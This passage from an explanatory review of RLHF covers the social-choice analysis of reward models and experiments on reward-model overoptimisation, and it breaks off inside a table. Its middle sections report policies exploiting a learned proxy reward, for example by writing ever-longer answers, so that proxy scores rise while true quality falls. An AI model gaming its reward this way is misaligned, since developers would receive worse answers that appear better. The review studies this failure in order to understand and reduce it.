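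A wins because a comparison records which answer a person prefers and very little about how much they care. Wrong labels are not the cause. Raters in the larger group do pick B 12% of the time although they value A more, but correcting all of those errors would raise A's share from 53% to 60%. More labels of the same kind would only make the 53% estimate more precise. Less reliable choices would help, because with s = 1, people with a mild preference waver more than people with a strong one, and B wins 56% of the comparisons.

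A very different population could produce the same labels. If all users valued A 0.011 more than B, A would again win 53% of the time, and it would also be the better answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ambiguity arises whenever the chance of choosing an answer is not a straight-line function of the gap in value. A developer cannot tell from pooled win rates alone which population the model will serve.

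### What a single reward counts

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways to combine preferences, offers a precise description of what the Bradley-Terry fit does with three or more answers. The *Borda score* of an answer is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random answer from the comparison data. During training, raising an answer's reward lowers the loss as long as the answer wins more often in the data than the model predicts. Training settles when the two rates agree for every answer y:

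average over z of P(y beats z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

Here z is a random answer from the comparison data, so the left side is the Borda score of y. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the effect with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of the 15 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest reward even though a majority prefers blue to each of the other colours. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but there is a case for red, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. Borda counting favours answers that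 most people can accept over answers that divide them, which critics say rewards blandness.

The result also depends on how common green is, which is harder to defend because nobody ranks green first. If red and blue are equally common in the comparison data, red gets the higher reward when green makes up more than 20% of the answers, and blue does when green makes up less. A developer could easily cross that threshold by accident, because language models often write one answer in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that Bradley-Terry training is not robust to such near-copies, and a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The developer then has to decide which answers count as close.

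Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the Borda result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which criterion the rater applied. They show that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda score, which can produce a different ranking from average value. They propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In the opening example, the developer would see from a wide spread in B's scores that there was disagreement about it.

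*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda result assumes the reward model can score every answer independently. Real reward models use the same parameters for all answers, which can cause worse failures. Suppose a reward adds up points for warmth and for detail. For 60% of raters, each unit of warmth is worth 1 and each unit of detail −0.9. For the other 40%, warmth is worth −0.9 and detail 1. Everyone picks the answer they value more, so everyone prefers an answer with one extra unit of both. But suppose nearly all the pairs in the data differ by either ten units of warmth or one unit of detail. Then 60% of raters choose the warmer answer in the first kind of pair, and 60% choose the less detailed answer in the second. The fitted reward is +0.41 for ten units of warmth, or 0.04 per unit, and −0.41 for one unit of detail. An answer with one extra unit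 of both therefore scores 0.36 lower, even though everyone prefers it.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that linear reward models can fail in this way even if the data include every rater's choice on every pair. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extends the result to richer models. These proofs show that bad cases exist but not how often they occur with large reward models, which also learn their own features.

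The same mathematics applies to a developer's conflicting aims. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* treats principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as voters, each of which picks a winner in every pair. Conflicting principles are easier for developers to handle than disagreeing users, because developers usually know which principle produced each label. They can fit a separate reward for each principle and choose the weights openly, although some answers will still be better on one principle and worse on another. How much real aims conflict is an empirical question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities after preference training. InstructGPT did worse on several standard benchmarks, but the survey treats that as specific to one training recipe rather than a fundamental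 limit.

### How much satisfaction a method can lose

In the opening example, the best answer is worth 0.64 / 0.36, or about 1.8 times, as much as the one that RLHF picks. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turn this ratio into a general measure. The *distortion* of a training method is

best achievable average value / average value under the trained policy

in the worst case over all populations, with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If the policy has to stay within some KL divergence of the reference policy, the best achievable policy has to stay within it too.

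Gölz and colleagues prove that some distortion is unavoidable when each user labels only one pair. In one case, s = 10 and there are many possible answers. A small group, 4.8% of users, values one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining users value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. Each comparison between the special answer and another splits exactly 50 to 50, because the small group cares 100 times as much as everyone else but its choices lie only 20 times as far from an even split, and it is outnumbered about 20 to 1. Comparisons among the other answers also split evenly. The labels therefore give no information about which answer is special, and no method can find it except by luck, even though its average value is about 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of the others.

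In general, every method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is close to s/2 when s is large. Gölz and colleagues suggest a plausible value for s. If people would pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.3.

This failure is structural, but a different kind of label might remove it. Suppose each rater in the opening example judges the same pair twice, without repeating the earlier choice from memory. The two choices differ only 13% of the time, because most people have a firm preference. If everyone valued A only slightly more than B, the choices would differ about 50% of the time. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences under fairly mild conditions. They add that the time a rater takes to decide also gives information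 about how much the rater cares.

However, the training method has to use the information about which labels came from the same person. The s/2 bound still applies to any method that gives little probability to an answer that loses a majority vote against every other answer. RLHF without a KL limit has this property, as do most reasonable voting rules.

RLHF can do considerably worse than s/2. Without a KL limit, it puts all probability on the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion then lies between about s and about s²/4 for large s. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in s. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their setting, so it has the same distortion.

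A case with three answers and s = 10 shows how. Nearly all users value answer c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but three users in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The preference data contain c 10,000 times as often as a or b, perhaps because a stronger model wrote many of the answers. The reference policy, however, hardly ever writes c and splits its output between a and b. Almost every comparison that involves a or b is against c, and both nearly always lose. Because a few users strongly prefer b, it wins about 3.5 times in 10,000, while a wins about 2.7 times, so b gets the higher reward. In direct comparisons a beats b 73% of the time, but these are too rare to affect the fit. Since the KL limit prevents the policy from moving to c, RLHF moves it to b, which is worth 0.0003 on average, instead of a, which is worth 0.1, or about 330 times as much.

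*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos, Valko and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this problem. It replaces the single score with a model of how often each answer beats each other answer, and looks for a policy that no rival within the KL limit beats more than half the time. A policy that always gives b would fail this test, because a rival that always gives a beats it 73% of the time. If majority preferences form a symmetrical cycle, Nash learning without a KL limit gives each answer equally often.

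Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is never higher than the unavoidable minimum, with or without a KL limit. The proof is short. Although the logistic curve bends, it lies between two straight lines over the range of possible values, so for any two policies

win rate − ½ ≤ s × (¼ × average value of the first − ℓ × average value of the second), where ℓ = (σ(s) − ½) / s

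The proof for the Nash policy puts that policy first in the inequality and the best achievable policy second. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero. The best policy is therefore worth at most 1 / (4ℓ) times as much as the Nash policy, which is the formula for the minimum. The proof for RLHF has to compare both answers with random third answers, so it uses the straight-line bound twice, which squares the factor.

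However, Nash learning would still pick A in the opening example, where A wins 53% of the time. Without a KL limit, it puts all its probability on any answer that beats every other, however slim the margin, so a minority's preferences can have as little effect as they do in RLHF. Better aggregation also doesn't remove the need for coverage, because Nash learning requires good estimates of how often rare answers win, and its error with finite data grows as the rarest answer in the data gets rarer.

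These results depend on a simplified setting. Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time, give every user the same s and assume that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that RLHF differs from an election in ways that affect how such results carry over. Halpern and colleagues name two important differences. A reward model has to generalise to prompts, answers and people outside the data, and users interact with the trained policy, not the reward.

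### Two defences of RLHF

RLHF works in practice even though it violates many standard requirements for a voting rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, attribute this to how developers collect labels. The negative results assume that many people compare each pair of answers, but labels cost money, so usually only one person does. One answer in each pair therefore gets 100% of the votes and the other gets 0%.

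Under this assumption, and with a label for every pair, Xiao and colleagues prove that RLHF gives the highest reward to a *Condorcet winner*, an answer that beats every other. They also prove that if the labels form a consistent ranking, the rewards reproduce it. Both results hold because, with all-or-nothing comparisons, an answer's Borda score is the number of other answers it beats.

But the guarantee applies to the winner in the dataset, which may not be the winner in the population. Suppose a separate random pick from the five people in the colour example decides who labels each pair. Red always beats green and beats blue 40% of the time, so it wins in the data 40% of the time. Blue beats both of the others only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three colours get the same reward. Red therefore wins more often than blue, although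 a majority of the people prefer blue. A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts. If different people label those prompts, the model averages over their disagreement and the Borda problem returns.

Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a side effect of saving money. For developers who can afford several raters per pair, they recommend taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. The reward then ranks answers by how many majority votes they win, which is called the *Copeland rule*, and picks blue in the colour example. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already use majority votes in this way. However, a majority vote doesn't record how close the result was. In the opening example, A's 53% would look the same as 100%, and the reward model would lose what little evidence it had of a disagreement.

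Majority preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, even with three labellers, the chance of at least one such circle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) concludes from the same research that reward-based training is statistically fragile. The practical harm depends on whether the circles involve the best answers or only mediocre ones.

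Xiao and colleagues also question whether a language model should pick a single winner. Since a model can vary its answers, they propose that it give each user group's preferred mix of answers in proportion to the group's size. In the colour example, it would answer blue 60% of the time and red 40%. They prove that standard reward modelling fails to do this for some populations.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) respond to the exponential bound in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Haghtalab co-wrote both this paper and the original. They keep the disagreement between users but change the assumption about where the preference data come from. In the three-answer example, RLHF failed because c filled the data but the reference policy hardly ever gave it. Oko and colleagues let B be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's frequency in the data to its frequency under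 the reference policy. They also clip extreme rewards. For a range of KL penalties they describe as representative, the distortion is then of order s × B, up to logarithmic factors.

The logarithm makes this result much milder. An answer that is 1,000 times as common in the data as in the reference policy's output gives a B of about 7, and a ratio of a million gives about 14. If the pairs come from the reference policy itself, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open, the distortion is of order s, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. According to the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF does not usually break down simply because users differ.

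The exponential failure therefore comes from conflicting preferences and mismatched data together. A developer can reduce it by sampling pairs from the reference policy, as Rafailov and colleagues recommended for DPO. Developers who train on public datasets or on answers from other models remain more exposed. Matching the data to the reference policy does not remove the ordinary loss from disagreement. In the opening example, RLHF picks the answer worth 0.36 even when the two match perfectly.

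| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO (Gölz and colleagues) | Between about s and s²/4 | Can grow exponentially with s |
| RLHF with clipped rewards and matching data (Oko and colleagues) | – | Of order s |
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |

### The alignment trilemma

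Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, make a more sweeping structural claim. They argue that no RLHF system can have all of the following properties:

- *Representativeness*: the average value of the policy, as estimated from the learned reward, is within ε of its true average over the population.
- *Tractability*: the number of labels and computing steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.
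- *Robustness*: under a random disturbance, such as a change in the prompts or some poisoned labels, the average value stays above a chosen minimum with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a global population with ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001, they give a lower bound on the order of 2^d operations, where d is the number of dimensions of context. The bound is exponential because d yes-or-no features can describe 2^d different situations, or about 10¹⁵ for d = 50. A developer would have to examine them all if people's preferences in one situation revealed nothing about their preferences in the others.

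The main text states this bound without deriving it, and the definitions don't seem to require it. Estimating an average to within 0.01 in one situation takes about 18,000 random people at 95% confidence, whether the population is a city or the whole world. The paper defines robustness in terms of random disturbances, so a developer can test it by sampling. About 3,000 random disturbances without a failure would support a δ of 0.001 at the same confidence. Sahoo and colleagues get an exponential bound by requiring good performance under the worst possible disturbance, which is stricter than their own definition. Their full formula also has n in the denominator, so if n is the population size, as elsewhere in the paper, the bound falls as the population grows.

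Their definition of representativeness also leaves out much of what the word suggests. A policy that always gives A in the opening example satisfies the definition perfectly as long as the developer correctly estimates the average value at 0.36, even though 40% of users get nothing from A.

Real training does not necessarily face the worst case. Hanneke and colleagues showed that finite data are enough when approval follows a sufficiently simple pattern across situations. For example, people who want a warm answer before a presentation probably want one before an exam too. Nobody has shown that human preferences are simple enough everywhere, but the trilemma assumes almost no pattern. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the difficulties in particular settings. They also understate how much data current training uses. They put it at 1,000 to 10,000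 samples, compared with the 10 million to 100 million they think global representation needs, but InstructGPT already used 33,000 prompts for its reward model in 2022.

The paper is more convincing about a trade-off that developers do make. To get consistent labels, they often choose raters from similar backgrounds or give more weight to raters who agree with the rest. If a developer in the opening example dropped the 40% as unreliable, A's win rate would rise from 53% to 88% and the fitted gap from 0.11 to 2. The dataset would look cleaner, but the reward model would favor A, the worse answer, more strongly.

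### A separate reward for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) take the opposite approach in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They start from an impossibility result, which is that a single reward cannot represent the preferences of a diverse population. With two groups the core of the argument takes one line. The pooled win rate is a weighted average of the groups' win rates, so for each group

error of the pooled win rate = share of the other group × difference between the two groups

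In the opening example, A wins 88% of the time in the larger group, almost never in the smaller one and 53% overall. The pooled figure is off by 35 percentage points for the larger group and by 53 for the smaller. No reward model of any size can remove both errors, because it has only one reward gap between A and B to fit both groups. The smaller a group is, the closer its error comes to the full difference between the two groups' rates.

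MaxMin-RLHF's remedy is to sort raters into groups by their preferences, fit a reward to each group, and train the policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. With the true values from the opening example, a policy that gives A with probability q is worth 0.4 + 0.2q to the larger group and 1 − q to the smaller. The lower of the two is highest at q = 0.5, where both groups get 0.5. The average is then also 0.5, which is better than RLHF's 0.36 but worse than the 0.64 from always giving B. MaxMin-RLHF gives up some average satisfaction to protect the worst-off group, and whether that is fair is an ethical question.

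In practice the developer has only learned rewards, which have no natural zero point. The labels show that the larger group's reward for A is 2 above its reward for B and that the smaller group's is 10 below, but not how satisfied either group is to begin with. Which group counts as "worst off" therefore depends on where the developer sets zero. The best policy gives A 83% of the time if each group's least preferred answer counts as zero, but only 17% of the time if each group's favourite answer does.

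The method also does not account for group size. If the smaller group made up 1% of users instead of 40%, the policy based on true values would still split evenly between A and B, although A would now be better on average. A tiny group with extreme preferences could therefore have a large influence, and the result depends on how finely the developer divides the raters into groups.

Sorting raters into groups requires several labels from each person. Gölz and colleagues point out that the groups cannot be found when each user provides a single anonymous comparison. This is also a practical obstacle because the datasets open to outside analysis do not reliably identify raters, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk noted.

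A developer with separate rewards no longer has to settle on a single compromise policy. A model that can tell which group a user belongs to can give A to the larger group and B to the smaller. The average value is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76, which is more than any policy that treats everyone alike can achieve. The training problem no longer contains a conflict because the context is no longer hidden. Halpern and colleagues warn that such personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. For example, a user who thinks that rehearsal makes speakers worse would get a model trained to agree.

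## Experiments that optimise beyond the preference data

To find out whether limited coverage alone can make a model worse, researchers need preference data in which nobody disagrees and no label is wrong. Human labels don't meet that standard, and they are expensive because measuring true quality throughout a training run takes new judgements at every stage.

Researchers avoid both problems with a *gold reward model*, a large reward model whose scores they define as true quality. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and the researchers train a smaller reward model, the *proxy*, on those labels. They then optimise a policy against the proxy and score the policy's answers with the gold model.

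In the basic version, the answer with the higher gold score is always labelled as the preferred one. If the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising, wrong labels and disagreement between raters cannot be the cause. The remaining possible causes are gaps in the data, too few pairs, and a proxy too small to reproduce the gold model's scores.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model, a reward model from InstructGPT, had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the team set aside a tenth of them for testing.

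They optimised against each proxy in two ways, by ordinary reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n also moves the output away from the reference policy, by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

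best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a describes the early gain and b the damage that builds up later (Gao and colleagues write α and β). Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Under the second, the score falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

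Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline was milder. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 pairs. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. More training on the same pairs could not supply the information the proxies lacked. Going over the pairs four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as many pairs improved it substantially.

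A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, since it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early, in that it didn't raise the gold score the policy reached at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings, though it agrees with the theoretical finding that the penalty is a weak safeguard.

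Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Then an answer whose proxy score is 2 points above average has a gold score that is, on average, 1 point above average. Harder optimisation raises the gold score only half as much as the proxy score, but the gold score keeps rising. For it to fall, the proxy's error usually has to get worse on the answers that optimisation leads the policy to write. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, for which the pattern no longer holds. They expect this kind of failure to account for most of the decline, but they inferred this from the shape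 of the curves and did not test it separately.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. A plain quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for that exact formula is modest. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the decline can begin before DPO has gone through its data once, and takes this as a sign that overoptimisation is intrinsic to learning from preferences. But basic DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, so a gap in those pairs would explain the result equally well.

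It was unclear how the peak depends on the amount of data until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts. This peak increased linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

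√(ln M) grows very slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it from 2.5 to 3.6. If the trend continues, another gain of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a simple model in which the true reward of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about the others. At best, a policy can find the highest-reward answer among those 2M, and the expected reward of that answer grows like the square root of ln M. A developer should therefore let the policy's KL divergence from the reference grow only as fast as ln M. A thousand times as many comparisons would justify about 7 more units of KL divergence.

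The experiments support the slow growth better than they support this mechanism. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root explains 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% with it. The square root's advantage is clearer for the larger proxies. The curve also kept its general shape when simulated noise reversed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so their smallest dataset had two prompts and their largest had a thousand. The gain could therefore come from the extra labels, the extra prompts or both. More pairs of the same kind do reduce the failure here, so the coverage gap can be narrowed, but closing it this way soon becomes impractical.

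Optimising a flawed proxy also does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that select among finished answers. In that analysis, the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. For instance, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm.

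Still, the same curve keeps appearing in newer kinds of training. Many developers now reward models using *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a grader checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained this way on medical questions was tested on HealthBench-Hard, a different medical test. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak.

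### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model gives each answer a single score, so these experiments involve no disagreement between users and no competing aims. They therefore show that overoptimisation can happen without conflict, but they can't show how much conflict adds to it in practice.

Experiments that use a gold model in place of human judgement probably also make proxies look more reliable than they are. The gold model and the proxy are both language models, often with similar training, so their scores may be wrong on the same answers. If both score confident nonsense too highly, the policy can produce more of it and both scores will rise. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be correlated in this way. They also name a second source of overoptimisation that their design leaves out, the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. And once a policy has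 moved far from the original answers, the gold model is also scoring text unlike anything in its own training data, yet the experiment still treats its scores as correct.

Researchers can test for overoptimisation using human labels, without a gold model. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a human preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against the first model and measured its score on the second. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer improved the score on the second. This confirms that a policy can learn the quirks of one sample of human judgements. The test can't reveal a bias that the raters share, because both halves contain it.

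Lambert concludes that overoptimisation is unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* also describes it as a problem of measurement, not generalisation, which seems to count against limited coverage as an explanation. The disagreement is partly about which model is being considered. The policy may be maximising its reward correctly, in which case the fault is in the reward. But in the gold experiments, the reward model learned from correct labels and is inaccurate on answers unlike those it was trained on, which is a failure to generalise.

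### Training on the policy's own answers

If learning fails because the policy drifts away from the answers in the data, training on its current answers should help. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). *Offline* training used a fixed set of answer pairs, while *online* training sampled new pairs from the current policy at every step. Both used the same loss, related to DPO's, and started from the same pairs, which a gold model with 11 billion parameters had labelled.

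The online method received no extra gold labels. A proxy trained on the original pairs judged the new answers, so any advantage of online training could not come from more information about true quality. The online method still reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, which if anything favoured the offline method. The online method's advantage was large for summarisation and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and for conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers.

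Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it covers more answers. They saved every pair that the online method had produced, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result. This policy saw the same answers and labels as the online one, in a different order, but did little better than ordinary offline training.

Training on better answers did not help much either. When both answers in every pair came from the finished online policy, which was far stronger than the starting model, the offline policy barely improved on its starting point. It did better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. Besides covering the whole run well, the pairs therefore have to be close to what the policy produces when it learns from them. The theory of on-policy training treats coverage the same way.

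But shuffled data nearly matched online data on Chatbot Arena, and also when Tang and colleagues switched to a simpler loss that only makes the winning answers more likely. When they enlarged the policy from 770 million parameters to 11 billion, the gap between shuffled and online data narrowed on two of the three tasks they tested. Coverage may therefore explain more of online training's advantage, and the order of the data less, in the much larger models that developers train today.

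Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when fresh samples matter. They designed tasks in which the true reward depended only on an answer's length, so they could measure it exactly. In one task the shortest answers were best, although the reference policy rarely produced very short ones. In another, answers of average length were best. They trained a reward model on labelled pairs, then trained the policy on samples of varying freshness.

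Fresher samples improved results in the first task but made little difference in the second, so the benefit depends on how far the best answers are from what the model already writes. In a more realistic test, a gold model scored answers to ordinary instructions, and the fresher the samples were, the higher the answers scored.

Tajwar and colleagues expect real preference data to resemble the first task, since raters tend to prefer answers much longer than models' initial ones. This is a plausible reason to sample from the current policy, unless raters like length for its own sake. In that case, fresh samples would also help the model learn the bias they share faster.

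### Whether fresh labels remove the failure

In the online trials, the reward model stayed the same while the policy changed. Developers can also update the reward model through *iterated RLHF*, in which raters label answers from the latest policy, the developer trains a new reward model, and the cycle repeats.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of training a new reward model for each round. If a policy covers a total distance d in m equal rounds, its final gold score should be b × d × ln m higher than with a single round. The gains shrink quickly, with the second round adding 0.69 × b × d, the third 0.41 × b × d and the fourth 0.29 × b × d.

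In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs of answers, and the policy then trained against a new proxy.

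In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it no longer collapsed. The best approach was to train each proxy on the pairs from all rounds so far and restart the policy from the reference model each round.

Pooling the rounds also adds data, which would help even if the new pairs were no better than the old ones. However, Wolf and colleagues also trained proxies on the latest round alone, which kept the amount of data constant, and the collapse still disappeared. The new answers must therefore have made the difference. Under the definitions used for the four explanations, this points to a gap in response coverage.

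Fresh labels reduced overoptimisation, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, as the formula would suggest, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whichever method the team used. In every round, the proxy's scores diverged from the gold scores again once the policy had moved far enough. Fresh labels therefore mostly postpone the failure by extending the range in which a developer can trust the reward model. A policy that trains for long enough can still leave that range, though postponement may be enough if the developer stops training in time.

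Collecting the labels early is also safer. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, a policy that had overoptimised twice did not recover, even with a better reward model. Its answers had become too uniform for training to find better ones. Mixing the old and new policies helped, but the worst cases still did not recover. These results differ from Gao and colleagues' calculation, which assumes that rounds simply build on one another.

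### Unfamiliar answers and prompts

All of these experiments study answers that drift away from the preference data. The prompts are mostly of the same kind, and Tang and colleagues even evaluated on the training prompts. Developers also need to know what happens in new situations.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports on a reward model that picked the better answer in 72.3% of familiar pairs. Its accuracy fell to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones, and to 70.3% when they translated the prompts into other languages. Guessing would give 50%, so the changed answers removed about 30% of the model's advantage over chance and the translated prompts about 9%. Translation is a mild test of new situations, because a translated prompt still asks for the same thing. The survey also reports that the rewards implied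 by a DPO policy lose up to 7% more accuracy than a separate reward model does when the answers come from a different policy.

*RMGAP* (2026) is a harder test. Each question has four answers in different styles, and each answer has a prompt that asks for its style. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise definition but not a talk to teenagers. Three Skywork reward models got between 65% and 70% of the pairs right. The prompt makes clear what the user wants, so disagreement between users can't explain the mistakes. These figures alone don't show how much of the error is due to unfamiliar requests, because reward models also make mistakes on familiar ones.

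Despite weaknesses like these, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF generalised to new prompts better than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also describes RLHF models' generalisation to new prompts as impressive. This is evidence against the idea that missing situations hurt every method equally. RLHF may generalise well because the reward model learns features of good answers that carry over from one prompt to another. Li and colleagues present their generalisation bound as a theoretical explanation of such results, although the bound has its own coverage condition. Kirk and colleagues' finding is also only a comparison with imitation, so RLHF could still fail on important prompts.

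*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts that Kirk and colleagues also found that RLHF models gave less varied answers than supervised ones. Some loss of variety follows directly from the reweighting formula, which turned a 40% share for the warm answer into 99%. This loss also affects coverage, because if a policy always writes nearly the same answer, raters have little to compare and new pairs sampled from it will reveal less about the alternatives.

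### Safe behaviour on new tasks

A model may also generalise well in one respect and badly in another. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, often complete a new task but do it unsafely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that better training on the same tasks will not fully solve this, because the safe way to do something depends on the task in a more complicated way than the quickest way does.

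The nervous presenter may be an example of this. Changing the topic of the talk hardly affects the best answer, but mentioning chest pains completely changes the safe answer, even though it adds only two words to the prompt. Mathematicians measure this sensitivity with a function's *Lipschitz constant*, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. A function with a large Lipschitz constant is generally harder to learn from a limited number of examples.

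Slutzky and colleagues compare safe and unsafe controllers in *linear-quadratic control*, the problem of steering a simple system with the lowest total penalty. A task specifies which deviations are penalised. An unsafe controller ignores possible disturbances, while a safe one prepares for the worst disturbance of a given total size. They prove that the function from tasks to safe controllers has a Lipschitz constant (its maximum sensitivity to changes in the task) at least a certain factor times that of the function for unsafe controllers. If the other quantities in the formula equal 1, the factor is 1/(6p), where p measures how strongly the system's current state carries over into the next. The factor is about 17 for p = 0.01 but 0.67 for p = 0.25, where the theorem doesn't guarantee that safety is harder to learn. In simulations, the safe function was consistently the more sensitive one,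 even when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

The team then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, in three settings. The first was the linear system. In the second, a neural network flew a simulated quadcopter to a target, and the safe teachers either avoided dangerous zones or allowed for disturbances. In the third, a language model with about a billion parameters used software for managing customer records. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety rules such as warning the user about an invalid email address. The errors measure how far the agent's actions were from its teacher's, and they can be compared only within a setting.

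| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, unlimited data | Safe | 0 | 1,266 |
| Linear system, unlimited data | Ignores safety | 0 | 14 |
| Linear system, limited data | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear system, limited data | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids dangerous zones | 0.61 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Allows for disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
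| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 25 |
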